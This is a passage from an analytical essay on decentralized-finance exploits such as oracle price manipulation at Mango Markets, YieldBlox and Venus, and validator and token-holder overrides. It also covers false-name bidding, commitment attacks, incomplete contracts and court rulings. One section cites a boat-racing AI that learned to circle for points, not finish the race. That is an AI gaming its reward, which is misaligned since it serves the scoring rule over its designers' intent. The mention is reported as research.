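Suppose the attacker owns 100 ETH, raises the price in the example pool from 2,000 to 8,000 USDC, and borrows from a contract that lends up to 75 percent of the collateral's value. The contract values the ETH at 800,000 USDC and lends 600,000. The attacker gives up ETH worth 200,000 and loses another 100,000 moving the price, for a gain of 300,000. If the contract had only 250,000 USDC to lend, the attacker would lose 50,000.

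Requiring extra collateral protects lenders against small price errors. With a limit of 75 percent, the reported price must be more than a third too high before a borrower gains by abandoning the collateral. A stale price can be that wrong without any manipulation. In the crash described above, the contract would lend 1,125 USDC against each ETH when ETH was worth 1,000.

The cost of manipulating a price depends on the market that supplies it, while the reward depends on how much money is held in the contracts that read it. A lending pool can therefore become unsafe by attracting more deposits. If several protocols use the same oracle, an attacker can pay to move the price once and borrow from all of them. The attacker may also profit from a bet placed on another exchange, which the protocol's developers cannot measure.

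### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people could trade derivatives and borrow against profits on positions they hadn't yet closed. It offered a perpetual future on MNGO, its own token. A perpetual future is a bet on an asset's price that has no expiry date and in which one side gains what the other loses.

On 11 October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg put about five million USDC into each of two Mango accounts. The federal court in Manhattan that tried him found that he then took opposite positions in MNGO futures, selling from one account and buying from the other. The positions canceled out, so at first he could not gain or lose from a change in the price.

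He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle. Because MNGO was thinly traded, his purchases raised its price more than tenfold. The account that had bought the future now showed a large profit, and he borrowed against that profit. Within about half an hour he had withdrawn more than $100 million in cryptocurrencies that other users had deposited. When he stopped buying, the price of MNGO fell, and the profit that secured his loans disappeared.

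The size of the bet explains why so little money was enough. According to reports from the time, it covered more than 480 million MNGO at just under four cents each. Each one-cent rise in the price therefore added about $4.8 million to the winning account and took the same amount from the losing one. The losing account held only about five million USDC, so a rise of little more than a cent exhausted it. Any further profit in the winning account was a claim on money that the losing account did not have, but Mango still accepted it as collateral.

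Taking prices from three exchanges did not protect Mango, because all three markets were small compared with the deposits that depended on them. The oracle's prices came from real trades. Eisenberg said publicly that he had taken "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". A jury convicted him in 2024, and the trial judge overturned the verdict in 2025.

### A settlement put to the vote

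Mango's token holders could vote on how to spend its treasury. Eisenberg first proposed that they use about 70 million USDC from it to cover bad debts, and offered to return some of what he had taken in exchange. He voted for the proposal with more than 30 million MNGO that he had withdrawn during the exploit, but it did not pass.

Holders then approved a second proposal by a large majority. Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million, which the proposal called a bug bounty, the usual term for a reward for reporting a flaw. In exchange, the holders agreed to give up their claims and not to pursue a criminal investigation or try to freeze his funds. The treasury was to cover the remaining losses.

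This vote is hard to see as free approval of what he did, because many voters had deposits they could not withdraw and might have lost more by rejecting the deal. Mango Labs, a company behind the project, later sued him and argued that the agreement was made under duress. Federal prosecutors had no part in the vote and did not consider themselves bound by it.

### Thin markets and missed warnings in 2026

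Developers have had years to learn from such cases, and there is some sign that manipulating prices with flash loans has become less rewarding. *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports on research that attributes 55 percent of flash loan losses to errors in protocols' own logic, as attackers move away from oracles. However, attackers can still move the price of a thinly traded token without a flash loan.

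YieldBlox ran a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain that accepted USTRY, a token backed by US Treasury bonds and worth about $1.06. The token had almost no market, although the bonds have one of the deepest in the world. The pool's price oracle, Reflector, took a volume-weighted average of trades on Stellar's exchange over five minutes. On 22 February 2026 an attacker bought a fraction of a USTRY at about $107 in a trade between two of their own accounts, so the attacker kept the money. Rekt's *Yieldblox* (2026), by an anonymous author, calls this a 50-cent trade, but the amount and price it gives come to about $5.

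There were no other trades to average, so this became the official price. The attacker deposited about 153,000 USTRY, worth some $160,000. The pool valued the deposit at about $16 million and lent the attacker 61.2 million XLM, Stellar's own currency, and one million USDC. *73% Quarantined* (2026), by Blockaid, a security company that helped with the response, puts the loss at about $10.2 million, and Rekt puts it at $10.97 million. Blockaid says a safety check should have rejected any price more than 10 percent away from the previous one, but the false price had lasted for two updates, so the check compared it with itself. Rekt says instead that no check on price changes operated at all.

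Reflector said that it had "quoted correct prices", according to Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar*. This is true only in the sense that the trade took place, because a sale between two accounts of the same person does not show what a lender could get for the collateral. BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026) blames the pool's operator for how it configured the oracle, and finds no fault in the core contracts of Blend, the underlying lending protocol.

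Blend had gone through an unusually thorough review. A year before the exploit, its developers held a $125,000 audit competition that included formal verification, a mathematical proof that code has a stated property. Reviewers were asked to test the rule that nobody could extract funds without enough collateral for their debts. According to Rekt, the code still enforced that rule during the exploit, using the oracle's price for the collateral. The oracle and the market for the collateral were outside the scope of the review.

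Stellar's validators refused further transactions from the attacker's accounts, which trapped about 48 million XLM worth $7.3 million. The developer, Script3, promised to compensate depositors in full.

Venus, a lending protocol on BNB Chain, accepted a thinly traded token called THE but capped deposits at 14.5 million tokens because more would be hard to sell quickly. According to Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026), an attacker spent nine months building a position of about 12.2 million tokens, then used a gap in the cap's enforcement to raise it to 53.2 million on 15 March 2026. A 2023 audit had identified the gap, but it was judged at the time to have "no negative side effects", and Venus left it open.

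The attacker also bought THE to drive up its price. Venus compared two price sources and did not update its price while they disagreed. This check worked for about 37 minutes, but the attacker kept buying until both sources showed a similar high price. Venus then updated its price to about $0.51, nearly twice the earlier $0.26. The attacker borrowed about $14.9 million in all. When the buying stopped, the price fell to $0.22, and liquidators could not sell the collateral for enough to repay the loans. This left Venus with about $2.15 million in bad debt.

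BlockSec's *Venus Thena (THE) Incident* (2026) found that 254 accounts competed to liquidate the loans. Liquidators were plentiful, but there were too few buyers for the THE they seized. BlockSec calculated that the attacker put in $9.92 million and kept $5.21 million, an on-chain loss of about $4.7 million. Outsiders cannot tell whether the attacker made this back by betting on THE at a centralized exchange. Either way, Venus would have been unwise to assume that attackers would avoid schemes that look unprofitable.

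Anyone could see the nine months of buying. Some users had flagged the address, but Venus said it "cannot and should not freeze or blacklist addresses based on suspicion alone". This is a reasonable position for a permissionless protocol, and the attacker had broken no limit at that point. Venus could still have lowered how much every user could borrow against THE. It could also have paused the market during the 37 minutes when its own price check was failing. In replies to the post-mortem, two other users said the episode had caused their positions to be liquidated, and one put the loss at six figures.

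Nostra, a lending protocol on the Starknet network, disclosed in September that one account had borrowed about $3.5 million against Nostra's own token, NSTR. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reports that all the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000 that morning. The attacker had created a small new pool with an inflated price, and the oracle appears to have blended that price with an accurate one. One independent reconstruction valued the collateral at about $421. Pragma, which supplied the price, says it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk. Nostra had also paused borrowing against two other tokens in March 2025, when its oracle overstated their value about threefold.

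The three reviews and warnings failed at different points. Blend's reviewers had not been asked about the oracle, Venus had dismissed a finding, and Nostra, if Pragma is right, had kept using a source after its supplier advised caution. In each case, a low limit on total borrowing against the token would have contained the loss, as long as nobody could bypass it.

### Forged reports

An attacker who can forge an oracle's reports does not have to move the market price by trading. In July 2026, someone broke into the systems that supplied prices to Ostium, a trading platform on Arbitrum. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that the attacker disguised false prices as valid ones, then opened and closed large positions at an artificial profit. The money came from a vault that other users had funded to take the opposite side of trades. White's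 *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes a forged price update that made a small amount of collateral appear to be worth billions.

These cases are closer to theft with a stolen key than to the Mango case. Users who accept a published price source accept that markets can move, but not that an intruder may write the prices. The contracts cannot distinguish forged prices from real ones if the forged report passes their checks.

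### Validators override the price

People can reject a price that a formula would accept, but then users depend on those people's judgment. Hyperliquid, a derivatives exchange that runs on its own blockchain, faced this choice on 26 March 2025. Its validators publish the outside prices that its contracts use. It also has a user-funded vault that trades with customers and takes over losing positions when their owners run out of collateral.

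According to Hyperliquid, a trader took both sides of a 4 million USDC bet on JELLY, a small token, at a price of $0.0095. The price then rose more than fourfold. The side betting on a fall ran out of collateral, and Hyperliquid's vault took over that position. Cryptonewz's *HyperLiquid Delists JELLY After Vault Squeezed in $13M Tussle* (2025) reports that the vault was down $13.5 million at one point and that the trader had allegedly manipulated the price. Meanwhile, Binance, a much larger exchange, listed JELLY, and the price jumped again.

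As in the Mango case, the trader's loss on the losing side was limited to its collateral, and somebody else was liable for the rest. Hyperliquid had a mechanism that closes winning positions early when the losers cannot pay. The mechanism did not start because the vault could draw on collateral from its other activities, which made the vault look safe but increased its potential loss.

The validators voted to remove JELLY from the exchange and closed every position at $0.0095, the price at which the trader had started. At that price the vault owed almost nothing on the position, and Hyperliquid reported that the vault made a profit of about 700,000 USDC that day. The position covered about 421 million JELLY, so settling it at the closing market price of $0.037555 would have cost the vault roughly $11.8 million.

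People who had bet on a rise were entitled to that higher price under the ordinary rules. The Hyper Foundation, which supports the exchange, promised to pay them as if their positions had settled at $0.037555, except for addresses it had flagged. Most traders therefore lost nothing from the decision, and the vault's depositors avoided a large loss. But the validators had replaced a market price with one that suited the exchange after the bets were placed, and traders with no connection to the manipulation would have lost their gains if the foundation had refused to pay.

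Hyperliquid said that validators on other blockchains also sometimes need to act together to protect the network. It then tightened the limits on the vault and on the size of bets on small tokens, and moved delisting votes onto the blockchain, where anyone can see them. The first such vote came three days later, and the decision took effect when the thirteenth validator voted. The validators still have the same power, though publishing the votes makes it easier to watch.

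### Token holders decide what happened

Some contracts need facts that no market can supply. On Polymarket, a prediction market, people buy shares that pay out if a stated event occurs. To settle a question, someone proposes an answer to UMA, an oracle service. Fortune (2024) explains that anyone can challenge the answer within two hours by posting a bond, a deposit that backs the challenge. If the dispute continues, holders of the UMA token vote on the answer.

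In March 2025, UMA's voters had to decide whether Ukraine would agree by the end of the month to a deal to give the United States access to its minerals. People had bet about $7 million on the question, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. The voters answered "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that one "yes" voter held about 1.3 million UMA tokens, making the account one of the five largest in the voting system.

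The condition for profitable manipulation also applies to votes. Suppose the tokens needed to win a vote are worth V and would lose a fraction d of their value once people saw the result was dishonest. Someone who owns those tokens gains from a false answer if the winning bets are worth more than d · V. If many holders don't vote, V can be far smaller than the value of all the tokens. The amount at stake has no fixed limit. Fortune reports that Polymarket's market on the 2024 US presidential election grew to $3.6 billion.

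A false answer to such a prominent question would probably destroy confidence in UMA, which makes d large. An obscure, loosely worded question is a better target because voters can defend a wrong answer as a matter of interpretation. UMA also penalizes voters in the minority. This encourages voters to take part and agree, but it also gives them a reason to predict how others will vote instead of finding out what happened.

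It is not clear that anyone manipulated the Ukraine vote for money. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found no large profit for any of the participants, and UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack. A large holder may instead have misjudged the question, but bettors who had correctly answered "no" lost their bets either way.

Polymarket acknowledged that the question had been settled too soon and against its users' expectations. It still stood by UMA's voting process and refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure, according to Cryptonewz. It promised clearer rules. The contract paid out according to how UMA's token holders voted, although the bettors thought they were predicting what two governments would do.

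## Why voluntary and public rules can still be exploited

Most of the people who lost money in these cases could have read the rules beforehand and stayed away. Economists and computer scientists have studied why having that choice protects people less than it seems to, and some of their results predate blockchains. Someone who has read every rule may still not know who else is taking part, what those participants have promised elsewhere, or what will happen in a situation nobody planned for.

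### One bidder under two names

A blockchain account costs almost nothing to open, so a protocol can't distinguish one person with two accounts from two people. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies the same problem in internet auctions, where one bidder could use several email addresses.

They began with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which bidders do best by stating their true values, whatever the others do. The goods go to the people who value them most, and each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value that the other bidders receive. Suppose an auctioneer is selling two goods, A and B, to three bidders. Bidder 1 wants only A and bidder 3 wants only B, and each values that good at 7. Bidder 2 values the pair at 12 but has no use for either good alone.

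Bidder 1 wins A and bidder 3 wins B, because 7 + 7 is more than 12. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have won both goods, which it values at 12. With bidder 1 present, the other bidders receive a total value of only 7, so bidder 1 pays the difference of 5. Bidder 3 also pays 5.

Now suppose bidder 3 is not interested and bidder 1 wants both goods, at 7 each. An honest bid of 14 wins them for 12, the value bidder 2 loses by not getting them. But bidder 1 can bid 7 for A under one name and 7 for B under another. The auctioneer then sees the same bids as before and charges each name 5. Bidder 1 gets both goods for 10, and the seller receives 2 less.

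Changing the payment rule can't fix this. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for combinations of goods can always give them to the people who value them most and also make honest bidding under a single name the best choice. In the three-bidder auction, bidder 1 would still win with a bid just above 5, so if honest bidding is to be the best choice, the auction can't charge much more than 5 for a bid of 7. The same is true for bidder 3. A single bidder who values the pair at 14 must therefore be able to buy it for about 10, or splitting the bid would be cheaper. But then a bidder who values the pair at only 11 can gain by claiming to value it at 14, beating bidder 2 and paying 10. The goods then go to someone who values them less than bidder 2 does.

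The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction resists false names if each additional bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. This holds, for instance, when the goods are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a buyer than the last. The condition fails in the example because bidder 2 wants both goods or nothing. Bidder 1 adds no value when only bidder 2 is present, but adds 2 when bidder 3 is there too.

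Many DeFi rules also give the same result whether a person uses one account or several. Ignoring fees, spending 10,000 USDC in one purchase from the pool in the earlier examples buys the same amount of ETH as spending 5,000 in each of two successive purchases from different accounts. False names become dangerous when a rule treats separate accounts as independent people. YieldBlox's pool accepted a price from a sale between two accounts with the same owner, and Mango Markets accepted one account's profit as collateral even though the same man owned the account that had to pay it.

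False names also weaken reputation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a valuable asset that people can put up as collateral for good behavior. Someone who can abandon one name and open another risks little reputation by behaving badly.

### Promises that others must respond to

Supporters of smart contracts often see the ability to make binding promises as an advantage. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated than if both were aggressive.

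*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a divorcing couple who may each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward anyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, so both can do so and reach a cooperative settlement, even if they will never deal with each other again. The promise to cooperate has to be conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) reports that no one-sided, unconditional promise produces mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Smart contracts seem well suited to conditional promises, because other people can read them and their owners can't back out.

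Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, showed that the same power makes threats credible. In their model, a player who deploys a contract gives up some of their own future moves, and can thereby commit to an action that would be irrational when the time came. In one small example, the first player's best contract ruins both players unless the second player chooses the outcome the first one wants.

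Daji Landis and Nikolaj Schwartzbach later named this a "Stackelberg attack", after the economist who modeled a dominant firm that commits before its rival. Their 2023 paper *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* retells the example with a coin. Player 2 has a coin and may give it to player 1, who may then set off a nuclear war. Without contracts, player 1 would die in the war too, so the threat is empty and player 2 keeps the coin. If player 1 can first deploy a contract that automatically starts the war unless the coin arrives, player 2 hands over the coin. No war happens, and player 2 has chosen freely at every step.

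A more realistic example is escrow, in which a contract holds a buyer's payment until delivery. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) examines a published design for selling digital goods. The seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer rejects the item, the contract compares it with the fingerprint, and the dishonest party loses their deposit. If the price is 100, each deposit is 20, and the item is worth 150 to the buyer, she gains 50 from an honest sale.

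Now suppose the seller first deploys a contract that will deliver the real item only if the buyer has deployed a contract that will reject it. If she refuses, she receives a worthless file, gets her money back and gains nothing. If she complies, she receives the real item but loses her deposit for rejecting it, which leaves her 30 better off. She therefore complies. The seller earns 100 with or without this attack, so Landis and Schwartzbach have to assume that a player whose own payoff is the same either way prefers to harm the other.

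This design is safe if only one party can make binding promises, but the buyer becomes vulnerable when both can. If only the seller could deploy a contract, he would have to deliver before he knew whether the buyer would reject the item, and his threat would fail. Landis and Schwartzbach found that another escrow design with nearly the same purpose resists the attack. It sends disputes to an oracle that sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who provokes a false complaint might lose the case.

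These results are consistent with the claim that commitment helps people cooperate, but they make it much less comforting. Kalai and colleagues prove that two players with suitable ways to commit can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. These outcomes include both fair bargains and very lopsided ones. Handing over the coin is one of them, because its owner can't guarantee anything better against someone prepared to start a war.

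The outcome depends partly on who commits first. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that deploying the first contract is never a disadvantage, because that contract can be empty. On a blockchain, the order of transactions determines who is first, so anyone who sells places in a block also sells the chance to make the first threat. Order-fair consensus would instead give that chance to whoever had the fastest connection.

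*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments with AI agents that learn to make contracts. In some of them, the agent proposing the contract learned to keep nearly all the gains from cooperation. The ability to inspect other agents has mixed effects. Research reviewed in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) found that agents who can simulate each other cooperate more when distrust is the only obstacle, but that simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. The same paper mentions one remedy, restricting commitments to those that are guaranteed to harm nobody.

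Checking a protocol for such attacks is hard. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method to predict the outcome when there are two players who can see all previous moves. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard when there can be any number of contracts, so computer scientists expect it to become impractical to solve as games grow. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that contracts already in use may be vulnerable, but their evidence is mathematical. The nearest familiar case they mention is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

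### Situations nobody wrote down

A complete contract specifies what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, summarize why real contracts are almost never complete. People can't foresee everything, and writing down even what they do foresee costs money. Courts can't verify some facts. A party who notices a gap may keep quiet because mentioning it would give away an advantage. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

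All of this applies to DeFi. Balancer's developers underestimated what an attacker could do with a rounding error. An oracle can record that a trade took place but usually can't verify that the buyer and seller were different people. An attacker who finds a gap has a strong incentive not to report it, unless the reward is large.

Ordinary contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but if one is in her path, she walks around it, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

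Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the comparison to explain why AI systems misbehave. An AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its actions, is also an incomplete contract. In one case they cite, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle around collecting points and never finished the race. They argue that designers can't avoid such gaps by trying harder, and that AI systems will need some way to draw on outside norms, as the worker does.

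A smart contract rewards only what its code specifies. Someone who exploits this usually knows that others would object, but if she is anonymous and the transaction is final, she may never have to compensate anyone for the harm. Rodrigues argues in *Law and the Blockchain* that smart contracts are as incomplete as ordinary contracts but operate outside the legal system in which courts fill the gaps with default rules.

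That was the attraction for many supporters. Sklaroff's *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* describes their hope of avoiding expensive drafting, court cases, opportunism and the ambiguity of ordinary language. This hope is reasonable for a simple token swap, which finishes in seconds and leaves little to interpret, but much less so for a deposit that stays in a lending contract for a year.

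Economists have also asked who should decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that in work by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, the owner decides, so the parties' joint profit is highest when ownership goes to the party whose decisions in those situations affect it most. A smart contract with no owner still needs someone to make these decisions. In practice, whoever first notices the gap and acts on it makes them, and that person may not care about the joint profit.

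Aramonte, Huang and Schrimpf (2021) argue in *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* that some centralization is inevitable. They wrote for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Vixio's *DeFi Is An Illusion, BIS Says* reports that they call the underlying problem "algorithm incompleteness", meaning that nobody can write code for every eventuality, so someone has to be able to step in.

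People have intervened since Ethereum's early days. In June 2016 an attacker drained about $60 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. Landis and Schwartzbach recount that Ethereum changed its software to undo the damage, and the blockchain split in two. The original record survives as Ethereum Classic. Hyperliquid's validators made a similar decision about JELLY in 2025, on a smaller scale and with their own exchange's money at stake. The people who can override a blockchain usually have an interest in the result, which a court is not supposed to have.

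Adding more rules can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs where only some tasks can be measured. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, they may neglect to teach creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. UMA's penalty for voting with the minority carries the same risk, because it rewards agreement, whereas bettors need the truth.

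### Losses for people outside the deal

The first welfare theorem in economics is a precise form of the claim that voluntary exchange benefits everyone. If markets are perfectly competitive and complete, voluntary trade leads to an outcome where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, "complete" means that people can trade everything that matters to them, including the effects of other people's deals. A depositor in a lending contract would therefore need to be able to pay strangers not to make trades that endanger her money. She has no practical way to do this, since she doesn't know who they are and new ones can always appear.

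If two people trade a token at fifty times its usual price and nobody else relies on that price, the trade affects only them. But if a lending contract uses the price to value the token as collateral, its depositors can lose everything the contract lends. The depositors agreed to a rule for setting prices but had no say in the trade. The traders need not be dishonest, because a typing error in a thin market could have the same effect.

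An outsider's loss is not always a fair objection. A new exchange with lower fees takes business from the people who supply funds to an older one, which is ordinary competition. An arbitrageur who corrects a pool's price also costs its suppliers money, but they accepted this risk in return for fees, and the correction helps other traders. The lending pool's depositors, by contrast, get nothing for their loss, and the false price makes the market less informative.

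Binding promises can also create losses of this kind. Kalai and colleagues discuss shops that promise to match any competitor's price. If every shop makes this promise, cutting prices no longer attracts customers, because the other shops automatically match the cut. Each shop then does best by charging what a monopolist would, so buyers pay more even though every promise is public and voluntary.

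Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, find a similar effect in the auctions for space in a block. Suppose a block has room for two transactions and three users value a place at 6, 8 and 10. Normally the two highest bidders each pay just over 6. Now the third user deploys a contract that will bid almost nothing if the other two bid even less, and will otherwise bid as usual. If they accept, the third user gets a place nearly free, and the other two have equal chances of getting the remaining one:

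| | Ordinary auction | With the contract (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| User who values a place at 6 | 0 | 3 |
| User who values a place at 8 | 2 | 4 |
| User who values a place at 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Seller of the block space | 12 | almost 0 |

All three users gain, so they all agree. The seller loses 12 while the users gain only 11, because the second place sometimes goes to the person who values it less. The scheme depends on the users valuing places fairly similarly. In this example, the second user would refuse if a place were worth more than 12 to her, although the leader could win over a few such users by promising them free places too. In a larger model with values spread evenly over a range, the scheme works with high probability as long as transactions outnumber places by no more than about 53 percent.

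Sun and colleagues count MEV among the effects that deals can have on others. A searcher and a builder may both be content with their deal over a sandwich attack, but the trader they target gets a worse price.

### Are closed systems any better?

Defenders of open protocols argue that banks, exchanges and advertising platforms face the same temptations and hide what they do about them. Sun and colleagues cite the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions to warn against trusting a single coordinator, even one with a long-term reputation to protect. They also describe an auctioneer who sees all the bids and then adds a fake one to raise the price the winner pays. Most of the team work for Flashbots or the Ethereum Foundation, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the argument is sound. Researchers could count millions of sandwich attacks because the blockchain's record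 is public, whereas a private exchange's customers can't check its records in the same way.

But they do have a company to complain to. The cases against Google were possible because there was a known defendant with records to hand over. Abuse is easier to measure when a protocol is open and easier to punish when it has a known operator, but a protocol may have only one of these features.

Defenders also point out that users can leave a protocol they dislike, which protects them against bad terms but much less against sudden losses. Beanstalk's depositors had no chance to leave between the vote and the theft, and after the attack on Kelp's bridge, Aave's main pools ran out of money for withdrawals within hours. Leaving can also harm those who remain, since a pool's price becomes cheaper to manipulate as suppliers withdraw. And people often don't leave when they could. Most newly sandwiched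 traders had still not tried a private channel two months later.

### Does open attack make protocols safer?

The most ambitious claim in the defense is that constant attack improves protocols. A contract that publicly holds $1 billion gives attackers a huge incentive to break it, so one that survives for years has passed a harder test than any laboratory could set. Developers can read about each failure and avoid repeating it.

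If that were happening across the industry, exploits should become rarer or less costly. Beyer, who works at the audit firm Oak Security, gives these figures by year:

| | Incidents | Losses | Incidents at audited protocols | Losses at audited protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 | $2.91 billion | 23 | $1.42 billion |
| 2023 | 53 | $1.28 billion | 37 | $0.82 billion |
| 2024 | 45 | $1.08 billion | 23 | $0.35 billion |
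| 2025 | 59 | $2.36 billion | 17 | $1.67 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 15 | $0.13 billion | 5 | $0.04 billion |

The number of incidents has not fallen, but the loss figures give the defenders more support. Without the $1.44 billion theft from Bybit, a centralized exchange, 2025 would have had the lowest losses of the four full years. These figures also include stolen keys and phishing, which are weak evidence about whether published rules are sound. They do not show how many protocols operated each year, so the risk to each protocol may have fallen even though the number of incidents did not.

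The evidence of learning is better for particular flaws. In a reentrancy attack, someone calls a contract again before it has finished updating its balances. Reentrancy fell from about 6 percent of audit findings in 2022 to about 3 percent in 2025, probably because developers now know how to avoid it. It still caused 14 incidents and $256 million in losses over the whole period.

Price manipulation has been more persistent. The attacks on bZx made the danger widely known in February 2020, yet the BIS cites a count of 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, with losses of $403.2 million. Variations of the attack succeeded against YieldBlox and Venus in 2026. The share of auditors' findings that concern oracles and prices rose from about 2 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. A developer can permanently remove a reentrancy flaw by changing the contract, but a safe oracle can become unsafe when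 the market it draws prices from shrinks.

Audits have a mixed record. In Beyer's data, 105 of the 218 incidents (48 percent) hit protocols with at least one public audit, and these incidents accounted for about 55 percent of losses. The loss figure depends heavily on Bybit. Beyer's totals for 2025 add up only if Bybit counts as audited, although a review of contract code would not have stopped a phishing attack. Without Bybit, the audited share of losses falls to about 45 percent.

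Audits probably reduce the risk of attack. The older survey by Zhou and colleagues took into account how many protocols had been audited, and found that attackers had hit a much smaller share of audited protocols than of unaudited ones. The 48 percent figure lacks that adjustment, so it does not show that audits are useless.

Audits also concentrate on problems that cause relatively small losses. Logic errors, poor code quality and missing input checks make up nearly 38 percent of the findings Beyer collected, but just under 4 percent of the losses. This may partly be because audits work, since teams usually fix what auditors find before anyone can exploit it. Beyer also cites a study in which five widely used automated tools would have prevented only a minority of 127 major attacks.

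Developers therefore seem to learn to avoid specific coding mistakes from open attacks. These attacks are less useful for preventing exploits that depend on market conditions or on contracts that other people add later, because surviving for years under old conditions is little evidence that a protocol is safe under new ones. The depositors who lose money in an attack are also seldom the ones who benefit from its lessons. After the Beanstalk attack, other projects could protect their voting systems against flash loans, but Beanstalk's depositors had already lost their money.

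## How courts have treated exploits that follow the code

Many supporters of smart contracts hoped to do without courts, but people who lose large sums still turn to prosecutors. Two exploits have led to prominent criminal trials in the United States. The defendants were Avraham Eisenberg, who withdrew more than $100 million from Mango Markets in 2022, and the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, whose trades took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 2023. Federal judges in Manhattan acquitted all three of wire fraud. Both rulings were narrower than "code is law", the theory that any use of a protocol is permissible if its code allows it, although DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* calls the first a rare courtroom victory for the theory's believers.

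### Whether anyone can deceive a contract

Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically. The false statements must be material, meaning that they could influence the recipient's decision. Someone who calls a smart contract seems to make no statement. She sends an input, and the contract applies its formula, which gives the same result to anyone who sends the same input in the same circumstances, whatever their motives. The depositors can't say that she lied to them, because they never dealt with her. They chose a system that doesn't require users to give reasons, and its developers could have published a rule against her trade.

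Defendants can also appeal to fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what is criminal before they do it. Traders on permissionless protocols compete by finding profitable moves that others have missed. If no written rule separates criminal moves from legal ones, prosecutors end up deciding which are criminal after they see who lost money. In the Peraire-Bueno case, prosecutors treated the owners of sandwich bots as victims.

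The opposing view is that deceiving a program can be fraud even if no human reads the false statement. Much commerce already runs through software, so if fraud required a human reader, companies would lose legal protection each time they replaced a clerk with a program. Someone who enters a false income in an online loan application may receive the money before anyone reads the form, but few people would call that honest just because the bank's program approved it. People also lose money when a smart contract pays out to an exploiter. Code that allows a withdrawal makes it possible, but doesn't show that the owner consented, any more than a weak lock shows consent to a burglary.

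The Fraud Act 2006 addresses part of this problem in English law by recognizing that a person can make a representation to a system or device designed to respond to communications, even without human involvement. The representation must still be false. The two American cases also depended on whether there was a false representation, and neither judge needed to hold that nobody can defraud a program.

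### The word "borrow"

*United States of America v. Avraham Eisenberg* (2023), the US Department of Justice's indictment in the Mango case, describes a scheme to fraudulently obtain about $110 million from the exchange and its investors. After a ten-day trial in 2024, a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. The department called this its first case of open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency.

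Open-market manipulation is distorting a market by trading in it, without making an openly fraudulent statement. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that prosecutors often try to get around the lack of a fraudulent statement. They may argue that a trade implied something false, or that the two sides owed each other a duty of confidence even though they were strangers.

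On 23 May 2025, the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned the whole verdict. Prosecutors had argued that by using Mango's "borrow" function, Eisenberg implied that he would repay the money and that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian rejected both arguments and acquitted him of wire fraud. DL News reports that Mango had no terms of service and that the judge found no evidence that it required users to promise repayment. The function could just as well have been labeled "access collateral". Mango measured the collateral's value automatically, so in the judge's view Eisenberg had said nothing untrue about it.

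The first part of this reasoning fits how DeFi lending works. A borrower whose collateral loses value in an ordinary crash may abandon it instead of repaying the loan, and lenders set borrowing limits with this in mind.

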